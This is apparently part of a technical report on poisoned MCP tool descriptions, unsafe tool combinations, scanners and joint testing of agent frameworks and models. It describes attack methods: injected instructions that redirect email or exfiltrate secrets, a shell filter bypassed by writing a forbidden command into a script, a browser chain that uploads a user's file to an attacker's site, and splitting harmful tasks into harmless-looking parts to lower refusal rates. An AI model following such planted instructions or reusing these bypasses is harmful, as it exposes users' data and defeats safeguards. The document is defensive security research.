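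An outsider can change a tool's description only by compromising the supplier or its server, but can get text into the tool's output by writing something the tool will read. Someone with good reason to trust a supplier therefore has good reason to trust its tools' descriptions, but not everything those tools return.

Test results for attacks through tool outputs may not apply to attacks through tool descriptions, or vice versa. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a study of automated tool poisoning, notes that earlier injection methods became much less successful when attackers moved the instructions from outputs to descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act*, a study of poisoned descriptions, found that several defences against prompt injection also transferred poorly to descriptions that steer an agent's use of other tools. To interpret a low attack success rate in a product's documentation, a buyer needs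 to know whether the testers put the instructions in descriptions, outputs or both.

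## Why checking each tool separately does not show that the set is safe

Tools that each pass review can still be unsafe together, because safety is not compositional. A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever each of its parts does. Being open source is one example, since a set of open-source tools is itself open source. Someone who has to approve 20 tools will probably review them one at a time, but 20 passes do not show that an agent can safely load them all together. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, the email tool was harmless without the adding tool, which could redirect email only if an email tool was also present.

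### What a review of one tool leaves open

An agent's next call depends on several things at once:

next call = M(r, h, D)

Here M is the model together with the host's settings, r is the user's request, h is the conversation so far, including everything the tools have returned, and D is the definitions of all the loaded tools. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) similarly describes an agent as a policy that maps its whole context to its next action.

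Someone reviewing tool A can read its code and its definition, d(A), and can test an agent that has only A loaded. These tests examine M(r, h, {d(A)}), with no results from other tools in the history. Once the user adds tool B, the agent's calls to A come from M(r, h, {d(A), d(B)}), and the history can also contain B's results. The reviewer has not tested how the agent uses A with either of these changes, even though A itself is the same. The claim "A is safe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the other tools, as in "A is safe when this host loads it with B and C".

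### The premise that fails

Let Safe(S) mean that an agent with exactly the tools in set S never makes a harmful series of calls, whatever the user requests and whatever the tools return. The argument for approving tools one by one then has this form:

1. Safe({A}), from the review of A.
2. Safe({B}), from the review of B.
3. If Safe(S) and Safe(T), then Safe(S ∪ T), where S ∪ T contains every tool in either set.
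4. Therefore, Safe({A, B}).

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true, but premise 3 is false. It is a claim about combinations of tools, so reviewing A and B separately, however carefully, can't make it true.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, with only three capabilities, that tools can be safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose an agent with capabilities u and v can reach a forbidden capability, f, but an agent with only one of them can't. For example, u might be reading customer records, v posting to a public website, and f publishing customer records. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless privileges into a harmful one.

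Tools often depend on each other in ordinary work. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks included a step that required several capabilities at once. These were normal tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how many combinations are harmful.

In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is also safe, because adding a capability never takes another away. This isn't guaranteed for real agents. An agent that loses its email tool might try to send the message through a shell tool instead, and one that loses its invoice-checking tool might pay invoices unchecked. So uninstalling a tool can also create a set that nobody has reviewed.

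### The numbers for 20 tools

| | 20 tools | 21 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 20 | 21 |
| Pairs | 190 | 210 |
| Groups of three | 1,140 | 1,330 |
| All subsets | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |

The 20 tools form 190 pairs, since each can pair with 19 others and 20 × 19 counts every pair twice. They form 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, subsets, including the empty one, because each tool can be either in or out. A 21st tool adds 20 pairs, one with each existing tool, and doubles the number of subsets, because every old subset can occur with or without it.

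A company that always loads the same 20 tools has to assess only that set. The number of possible subsets matters if users choose their own tools from an approved catalogue, or if the host loads only some tool definitions for each task.

One test can't show that even a single set of tools is safe, because the request and the history vary. Franco and Gershenson calculate how many observations a tester might need to be certain that an agent is safe, if the tester can only watch what the agent does in each context. If the context holds L entries and each entry can have any of k values, the tester needs at least k^L + L − 1 observations in the worst case. With ten possible values and six entries, that is 1,000,005, and a real context can hold many thousands of words.

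Reading the agent's full description, including the model's weights, doesn't remove the problem in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson prove that the task is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. If the context, the values or the running time has no limit, no method can decide every case. These proofs use agents constructed to be hard to check, so they rule out a general guarantee, but useful estimates about particular agents may still be possible.

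### Why it doesn't help that most combinations are harmless

Most pairs of tools are unrelated. A currency converter and a calendar, for example, normally share no files and have no reason to use each other's results. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, had a language model judge whether one tool could supply or enable another on each of 100 MCP servers. The model rejected the connection in 79% of 9,871 recorded decisions. Many of the remaining connections are useful, and they are often the reason people install the tools together.

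Knowing that most pairs are harmless doesn't identify the harmful ones. Suppose exactly one of the 190 pairs is harmful. Then 99.5% of pairs are harmless, but an attacker needs only the remaining one, and a tester who tries 19 pairs at random has only a 10% chance of including it.

Checking every pair of tools by machine is affordable. Zha and colleagues measured about $0.0004 and 0.44 seconds per ordered pair, counting "A before B" and "B before A" separately. At that rate, checking all 380 ordered pairs of twenty tools would take less than three minutes and cost less than 20 cents. But the check would only suggest connections, and people would still have to test whether they are harmful. It could also miss a group of three tools that is harmful even though every pair within it is harmless.

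Spera proposes listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe when any one member is removed. A host with the complete list could check an installation by looking for a listed set within it. Spera says that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is computationally hard (coNP-complete). This appears to be a mistake, because in Spera's own model a host can quickly calculate what the whole set can reach, then repeat the calculation with each member removed. The approach is still difficult because the list can be long, with up to 184,756 entries for 20 capabilities, and because someone first has to know what each combination makes possible.

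### Harm from tools that nobody designed to be harmful

Zha and colleagues built a program called SCAN-MCP to find such combinations. Their main example is a server with two tools. One, execute_command, runs shell commands but refuses those containing certain dangerous words, such as the command for deleting files. The other, write_file, saves text to a file.

An attacker who can get the agent to use both tools first saves a script containing the forbidden command, then has execute_command run the script. The second call contains only the script's name, so it passes the filter, and the script deletes the files. Neither tool's code calls the other, so conventional program analysis finds no connection between them. The connection comes from the order in which the model or the user calls the tools.

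SCAN-MCP extracts the code behind each tool and uses a language model to identify where outside data enters and where the tool does something sensitive. It then looks for chains of up to four tools in which one tool supplies data to another or makes the other's action possible. For each suspected flaw, it proposes a sequence of calls and predicts an effect that a tester could observe.

The researchers ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 unconfirmed reports of flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains. To estimate how many were correct, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce every report in an isolated environment. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains.

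A further test checked whether the 19 confirmed effects required a combination of tools. It called only the final tool in each chain, starting from the same clean state with the same privileges and using valid, repeated and encoded inputs. None of the 19 effects occurred. This is good evidence that testing the final tool alone would have missed them, although it doesn't prove that every tool in the longer chains was necessary.

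Without the part that connects tools, SCAN-MCP still found all 105 confirmed single-tool flaws but none of the 19 chains. Three other analysers, which examined tools one at a time in this test, also found no chains. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports the same gap in the MCP security tools it compared.

execute_command was arguably already flawed, since blocking a list of words is weak protection. A strict reviewer could reject it because another tool might write a script for it to run, but that reviewer would no longer be judging the tool separately. Rejecting every tool that another tool could make dangerous would also exclude much of what makes agents useful, including most tools for running code or sending messages.

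Another confirmed chain involved a browser server without any such filter. The agent opened an attacker's website, clicked its file-selection button, and uploaded a sensitive file from the user's computer. Opening pages, clicking buttons and uploading files are normal browser functions. The supplier of a widely used browser server first told the researchers that the problem was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the upload tool handled file paths. Changing one tool can therefore sometimes make a combination safe, once someone has found the combination.

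The model might refuse to carry out a harmful chain, but this safeguard may be unreliable. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they received the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts, the refusal rate fell to between 6% and 17%. Each part ran in a separate session, so an agent that can see the entire chain may refuse more often.

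SCAN-MCP's results are narrower than the general argument because the program analyses only chains within one server. The researchers also assume that the server is honest and that the attacker can call its tools through ordinary prompts. If write_file and execute_command came from different suppliers and could both reach the same folder, the same attack should work, but the study doesn't measure how often such cases occur.

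The 19 confirmed chains also came from only nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of the 20 the researchers tested. Multiplying 8,422 by 95% would therefore not give a reliable count of real flaws.

### Why the risk belongs to the session

The maintainers of MCP reached a similar conclusion in their March 2026 post on annotations. They wrote that because users combine tools from several servers, risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server", where a session is one stretch of work with a particular set of tools.

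Their example is what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, a combination of three capabilities that makes data theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker uses an indirect prompt injection in the untrusted content to get the agent to read the private data and send it out. The attack needs untrusted content to carry the attacker's instructions, private data to steal, and outside communication to transmit it, so it fails if any of the three is missing.

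The trifecta shows why testing pairs may not be enough. Suppose one tool reads a private database, another reads public web pages, and a third posts messages to a public forum. Each pair lacks one of the capabilities needed for data theft, so a tester looking for it could pass every pair and still approve a dangerous set.

One tool can also supply more than one capability. A tool for searching email gives access to private messages, including some written by strangers, so adding a tool that can send data out completes the trifecta. The maintainers use search_emails as their example of a tool that is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They also point out that a tool for running code creates the same danger whether it comes from an MCP server or is built into the host. A list of the tools in a set should therefore include the host's own.

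Labelling each tool with the capabilities it supplies is much easier than testing every subset. For 20 tools, a reviewer makes 20 sets of labels, then checks whether the installed tools cover all three capabilities. This method addresses only data theft, though. The script that deleted files needed no private data and sent nothing out, and the altered stock ticker in *Les Dissonances* led to bad advice without stealing anything.

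### An older result about secure systems

Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build secure networks from computers they had verified separately. They were working on multilevel security, in which some users handle secret information and others may see only public information. One requirement was noninterference, meaning that nothing the secret users do affects what the public users see.

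Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for deterministic systems, whose inputs completely determine their outputs. Ian Sutherland extended the idea to include systems that behave partly at random. His version, deducibility security, requires that a public user can never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

Daryl McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examine what happens when such systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), a report he wrote with Brackin, Foley and others, gives an example of two secure systems that become insecure when joined. The names Left and Right for the two systems are added here for clarity.

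Left counts every secret message it receives or sends. At some point it outputs "stop", then publicly reports whether the count was odd or even. Because Left can send secret messages of its own at any time, a public user who sees "odd" can't tell whether the secret inputs or Left's own messages produced that result. Left is therefore secure by Sutherland's definition. Right works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" instead of sending it.

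Now an engineer connects them so that they exchange secret messages and Left sends its "stop" to Right. Every message between them adds one to both counts.

| Secret messages from outside | Messages between Left and Right | Left reports | Right reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Odd (3) | Odd (3) |
| One, sent to Left | 3 | Even (4) | Odd (3) |

The two reports always agree when no secret messages come from outside, so a public user who sees them differ can deduce that someone has sent one. Each machine hid this information when it ran alone, but the combined system reveals it.

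This result shows that even a property that engineers have proved for each component can fail when they connect the components. Passing a security scan is much weaker evidence of a tool's safety than such a proof. The result is about secrecy in machines with exact rules, so it isn't a theorem about the safety of agent tools, which can also delete files or pay the wrong person.

### When composition can be safe

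McCullough also found a condition, called restrictiveness, under which secure systems do compose. Among other things, it requires that a secret input not change how a system responds to a public input that comes immediately afterwards. Right fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" switches its report between odd and even. McCullough proved in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. For Goguen and Meseguer's deterministic systems, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so the failure to compose arises in systems whose inputs don't fully determine their behaviour.

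Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved another of McCullough's ideas, that noninterference composes if the connected systems have no feedback. Feedback means that a system's output can come back and affect it later, as happens between Left and Right. They also gave a way to connect systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. Agents normally have feedback because the model reads each tool's result before choosing the next call, which may be to the same tool. The no-feedback theorem therefore wouldn't cover most agent sessions, even if their tools met its other assumptions.

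These results support a reasonable defense of separate reviews. A reviewer can approve one tool on the condition that the others meet certain requirements, then check each of the others against those requirements, which engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, a reviewer might approve execute_command on the condition that no other tool can create or change a file that execute_command can run. If the reviewer of write_file shows that it can save only to a folder from which execute_command can't run anything, the two reviews together rule out the script attack.

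"No malicious tools" would not be a sufficient condition, since the SCAN-MCP chains came from servers that the researchers assumed to be honest. The conditions have to cover every route by which one tool can affect what another does:

| Route | What the conditions must rule out | How someone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | A tool's description or result changes another tool's calls in a way the user didn't authorise | The host limits which text can affect which calls |
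| Shared files, databases or browser pages | A tool changes something that another tool relies on | A reviewer compares what the tools can access, and the host enforces the limits |
| Combined capabilities | The set makes a harmful action possible that no single tool allows | Whoever chooses the set checks the tools' capabilities together |
| Later changes | A tool, the model or the host no longer matches what the reviewer examined | The host compares versions and repeats the relevant checks |

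The condition on text is the hardest to meet. Reading the tools' code can't show that the model will ignore a misleading sentence, and a successful test covers only the wording the tester tried. The host also can't block all influence between tools, because some tasks require it. When a user asks the agent to email a colleague the weather, text from the weather server has to reach the email tool. A useful condition would let that text fill the body of the message but not change the recipient, and something other than the model would have to enforce it. Several designs for separating tools attempt this.

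Where the host does enforce such conditions, a reviewer could check a 21st tool against them once and add any new conditions the tool needs, without testing the roughly one million new subsets it creates.

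## Checking tool descriptions before installation

Reviewers can read tool definitions before an agent does, unlike most text that can mislead it. This takes little effort, and a careful reader would have noticed the instructions about email in Invariant Labs' adding tool. However, reading a definition can't show how a model will respond to it.

### Getting the full text

The reviewer needs the full text that the model will receive, which a host's approval screen may not show. The most direct source is the server's reply to a tools/list request. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, a security scanner for agents, has an "inspect" command that connects to the servers in a host's configuration and prints their descriptions without evaluating them. The output of any program used for this should include the description of each input, since these can also contain instructions.

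The scanner has to start a local server to get its tool definitions, which means running the supplier's code. Snyk therefore recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox, such as a disposable virtual machine. By default, the scanner shows the exact command and waits for consent before it starts each local server. A full scan also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, which may matter to a company whose internal tools reveal how its systems work.

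Some text is invisible even in a complete printout. Shen and colleagues list zero-width spaces, characters that change the direction of text, and letters that look like other letters. An editor that marks hidden and unusual characters will expose most of these.

The reviewer should also fetch the tool list with the same kind of account users will have, because a server may offer different tools to different accounts. If the host can log what it sends to the model, that log is the best source, since it also shows any text the host adds or leaves out.

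### Reading the definitions together

A reviewer should read the new definitions alongside those already installed, including the host's built-in tools, and can search the new text for the installed tools' names. It's also worth checking the installed descriptions for instructions that could apply to the new tools. For example, an installed tool's description might recommend passing its results to any available formatter, which has no effect until someone installs a formatter.

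The clearest sign of shadowing is a tool description that contains instructions about using other tools. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) includes a test case with a tool that returns the current directory. Its description contained an instruction, signed as if the user had written it, to save the directory's path to a file with a separate file-writing tool before starting the user's task. The agent doesn't need this instruction to look up a directory.

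Requests for unrelated data often appear in a tool's inputs, like the net-worth field in the stock ticker tool. The reviewer can check whether the tool could do its job without each input. Instructions to keep something from the user have few honest uses. One is to stop the agent from repeating a password in its answer, but that hides only the password, not anything the agent does.

A description may also present an instruction as company policy, like the rule about copying outgoing mail to an archive address. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) classify routing and approval rules in descriptions as a design flaw, whatever the supplier's motives. On that view, a reviewer doesn't have to work out whether the address is genuine. The supplier should move the rule into the server's code, where the user's company can configure and check it.

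Hao and Tan also propose a standard record for each tool, modelled on the lists of components that software suppliers publish. The record includes the tool's description and schema, its high-risk inputs, such as recipients and web addresses, and its role as a source of sensitive data or a means of sending data out. The reviewer should work out these roles from what the tool does rather than from its annotations.

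Automated checks of these records looked for four kinds of flaw: policy in descriptions, unrestricted high-risk inputs, missing logs, and missing server-side checks. They reached an F1 score of 0.727, where 1 would mean finding every flaw with no false alarms. Hao and Tan needed logs of actual runs to find two other flaws that don't show up in definitions alone: sensitive output forwarded from one tool to another, and text in an image that steers a later call.

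### Fixed patterns

The simplest scanners search for fixed patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that flags a description if it contains a command followed by a tool name or web address, includes text in a common encoding, or exceeds 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's and the MCP project's reference servers.

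| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Command patterns | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| Length | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The other two checks caught nothing that the command patterns missed and added three false alarms, so the scanner would have done better on this test with the command patterns alone.

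Some of the 25 missed scenarios put their instructions outside the tool descriptions, in places the scanner didn't check. Others put them in the descriptions but used wording, a language or an encoding that the scanner's rules didn't cover. The count gives every scenario equal weight, although some succeeded far more often than others in the study's main experiment.

The scanner flagged six of the nine harmless descriptions even though they had a good reason to name another tool from the same server. These errors are hard to remove because a useful description often includes advice on when a different tool would work better, and the natural way to write that advice is as a command followed by a tool name. Without the rule that looks for such commands, the scanner would have detected only the two scenarios that its length check also caught.

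A better rule would consider who supplies each tool. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which lists what the company's scanner looks for, classifies a reference to another server's tool as a serious issue, on the grounds that servers should be self-contained. A scanner that exempted references between tools on the same server would avoid many false alarms with little downside. But it would need access to the whole installation to know which server each tool name belongs to. If two servers have a tool called read_file, it may be unclear which one a description means. The scanner would also still flag honest references to other suppliers' tools.

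### A language model as judge

A language model can recognise an instruction even if it is worded in a way that no rule covers. Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, for example, can combine fixed patterns with a language model that assesses each tool. The difficulty is getting the model to distinguish malicious instructions from ordinary directions for using a tool.

Song and colleagues tested this kind of check on 503 tools, 377 of which had descriptions with injected instructions. PromptArmor, a detector based on a language model, read only the descriptions. It missed 60.7% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model given a general prompt, missed none of the poisoned tools but flagged 91.3% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with the 75% that flagging every tool would have scored.

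In their own method, a model first summarises what the tool's code does, then checks whether the description contains any action or requirement that the summary doesn't support. With Qwen3-14B, this missed about 4% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12% to 13% of the harmless ones. (The paper's results table and error analysis give slightly different figures.) Most of the false alarms involved descriptions that overstated what the code does.

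The comparison requires source code, so it doesn't work for a remote server that supplies only definitions. It also checks only for consistency, so a tool that openly describes something harmful will pass. Zha and colleagues ran a scanner, which made a similar comparison, on the 100 servers they had sampled to test SCAN-MCP. It found none of the flaws they had confirmed there, and both of its reports were false alarms.

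The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. In two of Song and colleagues' cases, the injected instructions disrupted the judge so much that it returned no usable verdict. A scanner should therefore treat a missing or malformed verdict as a failed check. The researchers tested only open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy ranged from 23% to 94% depending on the model. A current frontier model might do considerably better.

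### Inspecting the model's attention

Another approach examines which text influenced the model when it wrote a tool call. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which weights each earlier piece of text as the model produces the next word. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a normal call, attention goes mainly to the user's request and the definition of the tool the model is calling. When a poisoned description has altered the call, a tool that the model isn't calling also gets a lot of attention.

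MindGuard combines the weights into an influence score for each source, then calculates a ratio for every tool that the model did not call:

ratio = influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

Suppose the model calls an email tool, and the scores are 0.9 for an adding tool, 0.4 for the user's request and 0.5 for the email tool. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5) = 1, so MindGuard would flag the call at a threshold of 0.9 and identify the adding tool as the source. MindGuard calculates separate ratios for the choice of tool and for the inputs, so it can flag a call where only the recipient is wrong.

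Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 94% to 99% across several small open models when the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned tools. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all possible thresholds, so it isn't the accuracy a user would get at one threshold. The range was 81.6% to 98.1% in a harder test, where the harmless calls came from contexts with a poisoned description that had not changed the call. For Qwen3-8B, a threshold of 0.9 caught 91.2% of poisoned calls and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless calls in the harder test. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 caught all the poisoned calls but flagged 38.9% of the harmless ones.

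MindGuard needs the model's attention data, which commercial providers generally don't give to customers. A provider could run it on its own models, and a company could run it on an open model that it hosts. MindGuard also works only when the model writes a tool call, so a reviewer would have to run trial tasks to use it before installation. A legitimate reference to another tool might also raise the ratio, because the method treats any strong influence from an uncalled tool as suspicious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention doesn't prove what caused a decision and that an attacker could try to keep the attention weights low, though they expect this to be difficult.

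### What an alarm means when harmful tools are rare

An alarm's usefulness depends on how many of the scanned tools are harmful. Suppose a company scans 1,000 descriptions and 5 are harmful. The table applies the rates from Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner, and from Song and colleagues' comparison with code, using a 3.5% miss rate and a 12.7% false-alarm rate.

| | Pattern scanner | Comparison with code |
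|---|---|---|
| Harmful descriptions flagged | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Harmful descriptions missed | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless descriptions flagged | 71.6 | 126.4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Harmful share of unflagged descriptions | 1 in 333 | About 1 in 5,000 |

A reviewer using the pattern scanner would have to read about 74 flagged descriptions to find two harmful ones, and the scanner would miss about three more. A flag raises the chance that a description is harmful from 0.5% to 3%, which justifies reading the text closely but not accusing the supplier. A clean result lowers the chance modestly, from 0.5% to 0.3%.

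Comparing descriptions with code makes a clean result much more informative, but most alarms are still false because harmless descriptions outnumber harmful ones 199 to 1. The two columns come from different sets of attacks, so they illustrate the arithmetic but can't be used to rank the methods.

The 44.4% detection rate is also per scenario. The 45 scenarios contained 95 descriptions, and a scenario counted as detected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions, so the rate for individual harmful descriptions could differ. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only nine alarms on ten servers.

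The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tools installed together. At 7.2% per description, and assuming the alarms are independent, a set of 20 harmless tools has a 78% chance of causing at least one. A rule that allowed only sets with no alarms would therefore reject most harmless sets of that size. For 20 tools, it makes more sense to read every definition and use the scanner as a second check.

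### What a clean scan supports

A clean result is informative only if the scan ran. In Invariant Labs' scanner, a tool on the allow list appears in green even if the scanner detects a problem. A separate error code means the scanner couldn't reach its analysis service.

If the scan did run, a clean result shows only that the definitions the server returned to that account at that time contained nothing this scanner recognises as suspicious. This can rule out some of the crudest attacks before anyone spends time testing the tools together. If the tool changes later, the host can also compare its new definitions with the saved ones.

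Checking a tool's description doesn't check the server's behaviour. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test with 82 servers that had been altered to do harm, for example by reading credential files or putting instructions in their results. In 52 of them, the tool definitions were identical to the originals, so no scanner that reads only definitions could have flagged the changes. Cisco's pattern rules caught only 116 of the 731 harmful sessions (16%), partly because of these unchanged definitions and partly because the rules missed reworded instructions.

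Scanning descriptions one at a time also leaves combinations of tools unchecked, although Invariant Labs' scanner looks for some risky combinations. Besides the three capabilities that allow data theft, it looks for a tool that reads outsiders' content alongside one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money. Rewriting the descriptions wouldn't remove this kind of risk.

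## Testing the installed tools together

A joint test shows how the model responds to a set of tool definitions on particular tasks, which can't be determined just by reading every definition. The tester runs the same tasks with and without the new tool and compares what the agent does. In the formula next call = M(r, h, D), the test adds one server's definitions to D while keeping the model and host settings (M) and the user's requests (r) the same.

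### Setting up the comparison

The new tool should be the only difference between the two sets of runs, so the tester keeps the model version, sampling settings, system prompt, host version and other tools the same, and restores files and accounts to the same state before each run. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, uses a similar design to study the effect of removing tools. It removes the tool descriptions and related prompt instructions, and keeps the model, task, scoring, budget and agent loop unchanged.

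The tasks should cover the trusted tools, especially those that send, pay, delete or overwrite, and many should be unrelated to the new tool. Invariant Labs' adding tool caused harm during an email task, so a tester who only asked the agent to add numbers would have missed it. The tester also needs dummy accounts and fake secrets, because a successful attack could otherwise send real data to an attacker. If the host loads tool definitions progressively, the tester should check the log to confirm that the model received the new tool's description, because a run without it is no evidence that the description is safe.

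Any extra text can change a model's behaviour slightly. A third set of runs, with a harmless tool of similar length in place of the new one, helps to separate this effect from that of the description's content. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study by Singh and Mittal that replaced a defensive prompt with neutral text of equal length and attributed 73% to 86% of the prompt's effect to its content. The same defence could also help one model and harm another, so the tester should use the model users will have.

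### A small example

Suppose a user has a file tool and a mail tool and wants to add a calendar tool. The test task is to email the June sales report to Priya. These invented results show what a tester might find:

| What the tester compares | Ten runs without the calendar tool | Ten runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called, in order | read_file, send_email (10) | read_file, send_email (10) |
| File path | reports/june.txt (10) | reports/june.txt (10) |
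| Recipients | Priya (10) | Priya (6), Priya and an unfamiliar archive address (4) |
| Wording of the message | Varies | Varies |

The agent used the same tools in the same order and never called the calendar tool, so comparing tool names would reveal nothing. The only suspicious difference is in one argument. The tester can search for the archive address in the request, the report and all the tool definitions. If it appears only in the calendar tool's description, that description is the source.

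Where possible, the comparison should use the servers' own records of what they received, because a host's messages can be misleading, as Li and Gao found with Claude Desktop.

If four of the 20 runs were going to include the archive address regardless of the calendar tool, all four would fall in the second column by chance only about 4% of the time. But even without this calculation, one email to an address the user never supplied is enough reason to reject the tool. Statistics matter more for ambiguous changes, such as an agent reading a second file slightly more often after the installation.

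### What counts as harm

The tester should decide what counts as harm before seeing the results. A reasonable definition is any action that the user didn't authorise and would object to, such as sending data to a new recipient, reading a file that the task doesn't need, or changing a value in the answer. A reworded message or an extra weather lookup is a difference, but not a harmful one. A person will need to judge some cases, such as when the agent saves a report in a shared folder instead of a private one.

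An agent can finish the user's task and still cause harm, so *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used two automated evaluators, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal. In one of its cases, the user asked about holdings in Johnson & Johnson and a poisoned definition changed the stock ticker to Tesla's, so the task failed and the attack succeeded. In the example with Priya, both the task and the attack would succeed, because the report goes to her and to the archive address.

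An overall score can also hide changes on individual tasks. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, compared models' answers with and without the simulator. The simulator helped with some questions, but the models also got some wrong that they had answered correctly without it, and these questions varied by model. A tester should compare results task by task, since a new tool could improve the average while making the agent worse at the one task that involves payments.

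### How many runs are enough

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same task can end differently each time. If a tool description causes a harmful call in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 35% chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful call.

A tester who sees no harm in n runs can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/n, so 60 clean runs support an upper limit of about 5%. This limit applies only to the task, tools and settings tested. It also assumes that the server's behavior won't change, but a hostile operator could wait a month before returning harmful results to a new account.

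### A joint test of 12 frameworks and 18 models

Shaikh and Montaruli carried out such tests on a large scale from 22 to 24 July 2026. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with a different set of poisoned tools for each of 45 scenarios. The agent received an ordinary request and had access to a folder containing a planted secret. Most scenarios were designed to get the agent to send this secret to a receiving server that the researchers controlled.

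The study's 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 scenarios give 9,720 combinations, which it calls cells. It counts OpenAI's plain programming interface, included for comparison, as one of the 12 frameworks. A cell counted as vulnerable if the agent made a call that matched the attack or the receiving server logged a request. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

Excluding 505 cells with errors or unsupported combinations, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 cells, or 22.9%. The strength of the evidence varied:

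| Strongest evidence | Cells | Share of vulnerable cells | Share of all cells with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made the attacker's call, but nothing reached the receiving server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the receiving server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the receiving server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The receiving server's log is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent or the framework reports. But most of the first row shouldn't be counted as failed attacks. In 1,067 of its 1,371 cells, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which was designed to record the call and send nothing on. A real attacker running that server would already have received whatever the agent put in the inputs. In another 290 cells, the agent read the planted file, which involves no network request.

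Attacks in the study's "semantic shadowing" category succeeded in 29 of 208 cells (13.9%). One scenario can produce at most 216 cells, so this figure almost certainly comes from a single attack text. It also doesn't measure shadowing as defined here, because many scenarios in other categories got the agent to misuse the legitimate server's tools. The broad tool poisoning category, with 26 scenarios, had a success rate of 27.2%. The highest rate was 51.9%, for attacks on how the agent fills in a call's inputs. Attacks that hid text in invisible characters never succeeded.

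### Why two frameworks had lower rates

Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the researchers found no framework that deliberately checked descriptions for attacks. The choice of framework still mattered for some models. Across these nine, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, while the median model's varied by 10.2.

Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. It refuses to load tools with duplicate names, which stopped 250 cells, and the study counted them all as resistant. Without those cells, the rate would be 123 of 492, or 25.0%, about the same as the others.

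AG2's rate was lowest, at 4.6%, and the receiving server logged no requests from it. The models running in AG2 still wrote the malicious calls, but AG2 rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, because a different way of executing calls would let the malicious ones through. An agent that can't complete outgoing calls will resist data theft, but it may also fail when the user wants to send something. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often agents completed the same tasks without an attack, which would have shown whether AG2 had this problem.

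At the other end, smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which the researchers think may bypass safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

### Models that refuse, and one that only said it would

The choice of model made a much larger difference. Claude Fable 5 was vulnerable in 0.4% of its cells, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description.

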